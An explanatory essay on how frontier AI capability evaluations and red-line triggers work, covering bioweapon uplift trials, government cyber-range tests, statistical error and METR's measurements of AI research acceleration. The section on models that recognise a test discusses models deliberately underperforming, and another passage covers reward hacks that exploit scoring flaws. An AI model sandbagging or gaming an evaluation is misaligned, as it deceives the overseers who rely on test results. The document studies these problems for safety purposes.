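Anthropic had estimated that the extra risk would be significant if scores were five times the control group's, and minimal if they were 2.8 times or less. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the capability. The averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out at the same time, was far enough below 2.8 for Anthropic to release it without the stricter safeguards.

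The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 18% instead of 25%, the same 63% for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 3.5. Anthropic later reported a lower ratio of 1.82 for Opus 4, but from a different trial, in which participants wrote virology protocols.

Anthropic's other tests were inconclusive. Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tool use and on knowledge of some areas of biology, but its results on knowledge specific to biological weapons were mixed. Anthropic could no longer show that the model had not crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

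The trial measured planning but not the practical stages of making a weapon. The hands-on trials that Anthropic and others had published by then either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

### When novices went into the laboratory

A much larger trial began the month after Anthropic released Opus 4. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

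The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. They received safety training and goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

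The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

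The models made no significant difference to the main measure. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. Participants with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

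The trial nevertheless provides little evidence that the models did not help with the main measure, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the low rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks. They estimate that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. If a developer had set its line at a doubling of the chance of success, this result would neither show that the models had crossed it nor rule it out. It would be better evidence against a fivefold increase.

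The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was modest. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. About 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image to one.

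Better elicitation might have increased the uplift. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. An attacker with more practice, or with software designed for laboratory work, might do better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so participants avoided several obstacles a real attacker would face.

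This evidence shows that a large improvement in written plans may lead to a much smaller improvement in laboratory work. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, because the company had to decide before the trial began, and the trial could not rule out a doubling. The trial ended in August 2025, so the models it tested are out of date, and Hong and colleagues caution against using its results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

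### From 1.7 steps to the whole attack

For cyberattacks, evaluators can watch a model attempt the whole task. In The Last Ones, it has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Its testers score partial progress too, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. Anterola and colleagues and AISI report these results:

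| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | After April 2026 report | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

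The comparison is not perfectly even because GPT-4o had a budget of only 10 million tokens, while the newer models had up to 100 million. AISI has found that recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the smaller budget probably explains little of GPT-4o's low score. AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, not two.

The two versions of Mythos Preview show why a verdict applies to a particular version of a model. Both had the same product name, but the first succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later one in six of ten. Chance could explain part of the rise with so few attempts, but the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had failed.

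A model can complete an attack even when its average progress falls well short of completion. The first version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps, little more than Claude Opus 4.6. A developer whose test trigger was an average of 25 steps would not have reacted. To give early warning, the trigger would have to be lower or apply to the model's best attempt.

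These results met the trigger that Anterola and colleagues proposed, but they could not show that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level, which requires attacks on hardened targets. The network in The Last Ones was small and weakly defended. The model started with access to it, nobody was actively defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

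### A harder network and the Critical rating

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that test, no planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details for its main systems, and has to take administrative control of the research section.

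AISI published its results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives the number of successful runs and their cost.

| Model | Successful completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

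The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen these behaviors in its earlier simulations.

The conditions of the test limit what the results establish. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results concern capability, not what a member of the public could do with either model. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the network was easier to attack than it might have been:

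- It had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended.

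The network was also small and unusual. It had no real users, no old systems and no cloud services, whereas most companies rely on the cloud. A real network could be harder to attack in some ways and easier in others, since old systems and careless users often give attackers a way in.

Other test conditions may have understated the danger, since better tools, a larger budget or guidance from a human expert could have improved the models' performance. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much either model would help a human attacker.

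Zero Energy also gave little warning. One model never succeeded, and the next one tested succeeded in every run that finished. A developer that looked only at full completions would have had no intermediate result to act on. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra that rating three months earlier, so the AISI report is outside evidence for a decision the company had already made. The strength of that evidence depends on which part of OpenAI's definition it concerns: exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

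The results fit the second description better. AISI gave the models an objective but no instructions for reaching it, and the models found their own route through a network where none had been planted. But a test on one simulated company cannot show that a model could find serious flaws in many real systems.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, has more evidence on that point because some of its challenges use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, about two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category. These failures are a reason to doubt that Astra can exploit flaws of every severity in well-protected systems, but they do not rule it out.

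A model needs to meet only one of the two descriptions to be rated Critical, so the failures do not refute that rating. The case for the rating is strong if good automated defences are enough for a target to count as hardened. If a hardened target must also have people watching for and responding to intruders, Zero Energy does not show that either Astra model can defeat one.

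## How wrong can the tests be?

A test can miss a dangerous capability or indicate one the model lacks. Some of these errors are due to chance, because evaluators usually observe only a few attempts. Others come from the test itself, and more attempts would not remove them.

### What ten attempts can show

GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would complete over thousands of attempts, could be very different from 20%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the model may succeed rarely or more than half the time. If the true rate were at the bottom of this range, the model would succeed two or more times in only about one of every 40 ten-attempt tests, and if it were at the top, two or fewer successes would be equally rare.

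A run of failures also proves less than it seems to. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can rule out only the rates that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left open is:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 15 straight failures, the upper limit is about 18%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 failures in a row.

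Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list success rates below 5% for three models that never completed the attack: Claude Opus 4.5 in 15 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in ten each. The failures alone support only an upper limit of 18% for Opus 4.5 and 26% for the other two. The true rates were probably well below those limits, because all three models averaged 11 to 16 of the 32 steps, but this is a judgement based on partial progress, not a statistical result.

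More attempts need not cost much. On AISI's harder network, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 59 such runs would cost about $10,000. Failed runs may cost more, since a model that gets stuck can use up its whole budget, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models.

Anterola and colleagues also propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once the lower end of the exact interval for its completion rate exceeds zero. Any success would meet this condition, because after one success in *n* attempts the lower end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.975<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is above zero for every *n*. In ten attempts, for example, it is 0.25%.

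That may still be a good rule, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. But how strict it is depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 59 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |

A developer that makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes from a model that succeeds one time in ten. Anterola and colleagues are right to want the number of attempts fixed in advance, since otherwise a developer could stop testing while its model still had no successes.

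A rule-maker who wanted to ignore lucky runs could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which would take three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below this trigger with the two successes first reported, but crossed it with the three that AISI reported later. A model with a true success rate of 20% would stay below it about two times in three. Anterola and colleagues prefer a cut-off of zero partly because any other would have to be justified.

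These calculations treat the attempts as independent tries at one task, so they don't show how the model would do on a different task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If AISI's network happened to resemble the tasks a model always fails, even 59 failures would reveal little about the model's chances against other networks. Evaluators can't reduce that risk just by making more attempts on the same network, so they also need to test the model on others.

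### Computing budgets and elicitation

A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Anterola and colleagues report that each tenfold increase in the token budget raises success on AISI's attack by a similar amount.

A hypothetical model might average 14 of the attack's 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 22 with 100 million, a gain close to the largest AISI recorded. If the pattern continued, it would average about 30 steps with a billion tokens. A developer that tested the model at 100 million tokens might see no completed attacks and conclude that it was below the line, while an attacker with ten times as many tokens could complete the attack quite often. The pattern may not hold up to a billion tokens, but the developer cannot assume that it stops at the 100 million it chose to test.

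A rule that doesn't specify a budget becomes more lenient as computing gets cheaper. Setting a fixed budget makes results comparable between companies, but the chosen figure may still be unrealistic. The rule-maker would have to raise it as attackers' budgets grow, or widen the safety buffer.

Weak elicitation causes the same kind of underestimate. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fix faults that would make it fail for irrelevant reasons. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens. The separation matters because testers who adjusted the software on the final tasks might fit it to those tasks alone.

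METR gives no figure for how much this preparation usually adds to a score, so nobody can correct a poorly elicited result by a standard amount. Limited time is one constraint on testers. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release in September and tested it on five tasks. After release, users have months to find better tools and techniques. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not intend it to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

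### When models outgrow the test

A test stops being informative when a model passes nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. The test can only distinguish between models that score somewhere in between, and models improve so fast that they don't stay in that range for long.

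METR's time horizons show how quickly this can make a measurement useless. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*), and *b* determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1 (an invented value), the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

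To estimate *h*, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR is quoted calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

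An interval this wide is no help in enforcing a line. If a developer had set its line at 24 hours, the model could have been far below it or well past it. The uncertainty about this one existing model was also wider than a forecaster's range for a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40.

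METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than ten months of progress at that rate.

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. An evaluator could write longer tasks, but someone must then time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost a hundred thousand dollars to make in 2024. The essay argues that the price keeps rising because each new test has to be harder than the last. It also reports researchers' opinion that Claude could not do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such opinions may be right, but outsiders cannot reproduce them as they can a test result.

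### The human yardstick

Even where a test still separates strong models from weak ones, its units can be wrong. METR sets most of its task lengths by timing paid experts, usually averaging the times of those who succeeded. The experts are new to the task, so METR thinks its figures overstate how long a professional who already knew the project would take. The lengths of long tasks are especially uncertain because METR more often has to guess them.

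Several reanalyses have tried to measure the effect of these choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR enlarged its task set | Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%; GPT-5 rose by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11% |
| METR corrected for random error in task lengths | The best models might fall by about 30%, or by anything from 0% to 60% |
| METR capped task lengths at eight hours | A fall of 10–15% |
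| ErnestScribbler counted people who failed a task | A rise of 28–47% |
| ErnestScribbler assumed a systematic error as large as the differences between people | A change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The corrections for random error and the cap come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the last two rows come from ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Counting failures lengthens the horizons because the people who gave up would probably have needed more time than those who finished. METR's correction for random error would shorten the best models' horizons by a similar proportion, so the two corrections might roughly cancel out, but nobody knows whether they do. With a systematic error of up to 2.3 times in either direction, a horizon measured at 12 hours could really be anywhere between about 5 and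 28 hours.

Errors in the tests affect the measured speed of progress much less. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally leaves the trend unchanged. An error that grows with task difficulty would change the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best experts, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too. A rule based on whether models are improving faster than before can therefore still work despite errors that would make a rule based on a fixed number of hours unreliable.

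A safety buffer based on task length can give less warning than its size suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost as METR had assumed. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its trigger at three minutes and its red line at 30 would have very little warning before a model crossed the line.

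### Leaks, shortcuts and tidy tasks

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has memorised 20 of 100 test questions that leaked into its training data, and can answer 60% of the rest. It will score 68 instead of 60, and a developer with a trigger at 65 will raise a false alarm. To reduce this risk, METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only through providers that retain no data.

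A model can also pass a test without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR uses keyword searches and language models to look for these "reward hacks" in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Leaked questions and reward hacks both raise false alarms, but they can also hide a real improvement. If an old model scored 68 with leaked questions and a new one scores 68 without them, the new model is better despite the equal score.

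Errors are hardest to correct when the test leaves out what makes the real act difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work depends on other people, earlier decisions and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

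The gap could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated horizons are not test results, and the companies measured different work, so these ratios don't directly measure METR's error. But they suggest that a developer should not treat success on a tidy ten-hour task as proof that the model can do ten hours of ordinary research.

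The gap is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for research. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked by whether the stolen data arrives, and the model can use that feedback to try something else. A researcher may not learn for months whether an idea was any good.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to deal with several of these problems at once in its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

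METR still gives models tasks that people have also done and measures difficulty by how long people took. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, so that the best models would again fail some of them. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

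Two of the new tasks show the difference. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

One explanation is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to questions like which research direction to pursue. If so, a test with only checkable tasks would overstate how close a model is to doing research unaided. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

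The new tasks also have weaknesses. When no model produces a useful evaluation, the test cannot distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that was nowhere close, so it may give as little warning as a test that every model passes. Human scoring is also slower and less consistent than scoring by a program. The longer tasks bring back the problem of using humans as the yardstick, because when nobody has time to do a task, its difficulty has to be estimated. METR can now measure a wider range of things, but it relies more on estimates and opinion.

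Measuring how much AI speeds up people's work has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. This makes the time spent on each task a less reliable measure of the speedup.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these errors could occur even when a model does its best. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may underperform, so that its failures look like those of a model without the ability.

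Capability scores cannot show how often models deliberately underperform. If a model hides an ability successfully, the evaluator records an ordinary failure, so any count of detected cases is only a minimum. Counting the models that recognise a test would not give the rate either, because a model that recognises one may still try as hard as usual. METR did not try to assess alignment in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, so its capability results do not settle whether the model would conceal what it can do.

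Repeating the test does not solve the problem, because a model that underperforms once may do so every time. Evaluators need a separate reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could.

### How the costs of error should set the trigger

Since no test is perfect, a developer has to decide how likely it must be that a model has crossed the line before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed. If the developer acts and the model has not crossed, the damage from the false alarm, *C*<sub>false</sub>, includes lost sales and unnecessary safeguards. If the developer waits and the model has crossed, the damage from the miss, *C*<sub>miss</sub>, is the harm that acting would have prevented.

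The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million and a miss costs $980 million. All costs in this example are invented. The developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the red line exceeds 20 / (20 + 980), or 2%, even if it thinks the model probably hasn't crossed. The table keeps the cost of a false alarm at $20 million and changes the cost of a miss.

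| Cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $180 million | 10% |
| $980 million | 2% |
| $19.98 billion | 0.1% |

A developer can combine the rule with a test. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that its model has crossed the red line. A model that has crossed completes a simulated attack in a fifth of attempts, and one that has not crossed never completes it. A single success would therefore show that the model has crossed. If the model instead fails ten times in a row, the probability that it has crossed falls to 2.6%. This is still above the rule's 2% threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards. After 12 straight failures the probability is 1.7%, and the developer can wait.

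Systematic error changes this result. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the test would miss the ability no matter how often the developer repeated it, because the elicitation is weak or the model deliberately underperforms. The probability of a crossing then never falls below 2.4%, however many times the model fails the test. If the developer improved the test enough to halve that 10% chance, 16 failures would be enough. After about a dozen attempts, the developer gains more by improving the test than by repeating it.

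The right trigger also depends on how the developer will respond. If the response were to halt development at a cost of $500 million, the developer should, under the rule, wait until the probability reached 34%. If it were extra monitoring that cost $1 million and prevented half the harm, the developer should start at 0.2%. This supports using several triggers, with cheap and reversible safeguards long before the line and expensive ones closer to it.

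The formula makes the choice look more exact than it is. Estimates of the harm from a dangerous model can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers the trigger about tenfold. The formula also assumes that one decision-maker cares about both costs, but a developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm and leaves most of the cost of a miss to the public. If a developer expected to pay only $60 million of the $980 million cost of a miss, it could apply the formula honestly and still wait until the probability reached 25%, when the public would want it to act at 2%.

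### Do false alarms discredit the lines?

People who want wide safety buffers expect no clear warning before a dangerous capability appears. Models may improve gradually past the point where precautions would still work, so they want the trigger set well before it. Their opponents reply that a red line that keeps raising false alarms will lose its authority, and that governments and companies may then ignore it when the danger is real.

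The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the largest version at first because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released it in November. Developers have since released far more capable models to the public. Even some supporters of international red lines think a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, and they want to avoid raising false alarms. They also think OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was reasonable given what it knew in 2019.

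GPT-2 is weak evidence against buffers as such. OpenAI was not applying a published threshold with a test trigger, so the episode does not show that a buffer was too wide. It also delayed a release by only nine months, which is much less severe than banning a whole generation of models. And a false alarm does not prove that a rule is bad. If a developer acts at a probability of 2% and its estimates are correct, 49 of every 50 models that just reach the trigger will turn out not to have crossed the line, and outsiders would see those cases as mistakes even though the developer was right to act each time.

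The public will judge the rule by those mistakes, so the objection deserves to be taken seriously. The loss of trust belongs in the formula as part of the cost of a false alarm. In the invented example, suppose each false alarm raises by one percentage point the chance that people will ignore a later crossing that costs $980 million. This adds $9.8 million to the cost of a false alarm and moves the trigger from 2% to about 3%. If each false alarm raised that chance by ten points, the trigger would move to about 11%. The two sides could therefore agree on the formula and every other cost, yet want different triggers because they disagree about how fast trust declines.

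Developers can keep that decline small by responding to alarms in ways that keep the model available. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as models that companies released with extra safeguards as a precaution against misuse for weapons. If those alarms were false, the companies paid for unnecessary safeguards and probably refused some legitimate questions, but customers still got the models. A false alarm that stopped a release would do much more to turn people against the red line.

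Other critics think that even a wide buffer is not cautious enough, because however early the trigger, a developer will eventually find that it has trained a model that needs stronger safeguards than it has in place. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its next stage of training will produce such a model, these critics want the stronger safeguards in place before that stage begins. Defenders of buffers answer that a more sensitive test can give earlier warning. But a more sensitive test is also easier for models to pass, and once every new model passes it and sets off the alarm, the developer can't use it to tell which models are close to the red line.

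## Where should the line be for AI that does AI research?

The fear about AI that does AI research is that it will improve AI so quickly that every other dangerous ability arrives before anyone has the tests and safeguards to deal with it. Anterola and colleagues add that it could concentrate power or make AI systems harder to control. A threshold for cyberattacks can start from an attack that criminals might carry out, how often they would try it and what it would cost. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm doesn't work for AI research because there are no such attempts to count, so they look instead for a jump in the speed of AI progress.

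Limiting who can use the model doesn't remove this danger either, because a company can keep a research model away from the public and still use it to build the next one.

### From job descriptions to speed limits

Developers first described this capability by comparing models with staff. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it produces a generational model improvement in one fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

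Anthropic also used both kinds of line when it split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model with older methods, so it rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. The higher line was two years of this growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 = 1,225).

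Both lines had problems. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like. The 1,000-fold figure was more exact, but it covered growth from any cause, so a developer could in principle reach it by buying enough chips.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

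Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress speeds up dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
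- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's growth. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold.

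OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much more permissive line than Anthropic's, since it requires progress at five times the old speed instead of twice. A company that made two years of progress in one could reach Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's. OpenAI may have changed its formula in its planned rewrite of the framework.

### How to find a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a common procedure: quantify AI progress, estimate the past trend, and test whether a new model departs from it.

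In an invented example, an index that combines many capability tests has been rising by one point a month. Individual models usually land within about two points of the trend, some above and some below. The evaluator decides that a model breaks the trend if it scores at least four points above it, which would happen by chance with only about one model in 40. The time this takes depends on how much progress has sped up:

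months until the break shows = required gap / (old pace × (acceleration − 1))

| New pace compared with old | Months until the break shows | Progress made by then, in months at the old pace |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 8 | 12 |
| 2 times | 4 | 8 |
| 5 times | 1 | 5 |

A small acceleration takes so much longer to detect than a large one that more progress happens before the alarm. The evaluator could halve the delay by requiring a gap of only two points, but about one model in six would then appear to break the trend by chance. With six new models a year, that is about one false alarm a year.

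The real delay is longer because the index measures finished models. If a faster way of doing research takes six months to produce a better model, an evaluator using the four-point gap would detect a doubling ten months after the research sped up.

The choice of past trend matters just as much. Suppose the index rose by 6 points a year until 2023, then by 12 a year because companies bought more chips, and now rises by 18. Progress is now three times as fast as in the first period but only 1.5 times as fast as in the second. Anthropic's current policy would use the second period, because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. This makes a false alarm less likely, but it also raises the threshold each time progress speeds up for reasons other than AI.

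The evaluator also has to decide which models to include. An index of public models would miss progress in a company's unreleased models, where automated research may have its first effects.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came close to carrying out this procedure inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work added up to about two and a half full-time jobs, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for analysing data.

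*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025.

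| Analysis | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Even a year of data could not show whether the rate of progress had doubled. The main estimate is good evidence that progress sped up, because its whole interval is well above 1, but the interval includes values both below and above 2. Under other reasonable analyses, the estimated acceleration almost disappears.

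METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the improvement in later ones, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The difference matters for a threshold because, under the first explanation, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and progress on work that needs more judgement may be slower.

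METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading of that share, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old pace. The actual pace is 1.9 times the old pace, so it would be only about 1.6 times what Anthropic should expect without AI, less than the doubling its policy requires. This calculation is rough, but it shows that Anthropic's two comparisons can give different answers.

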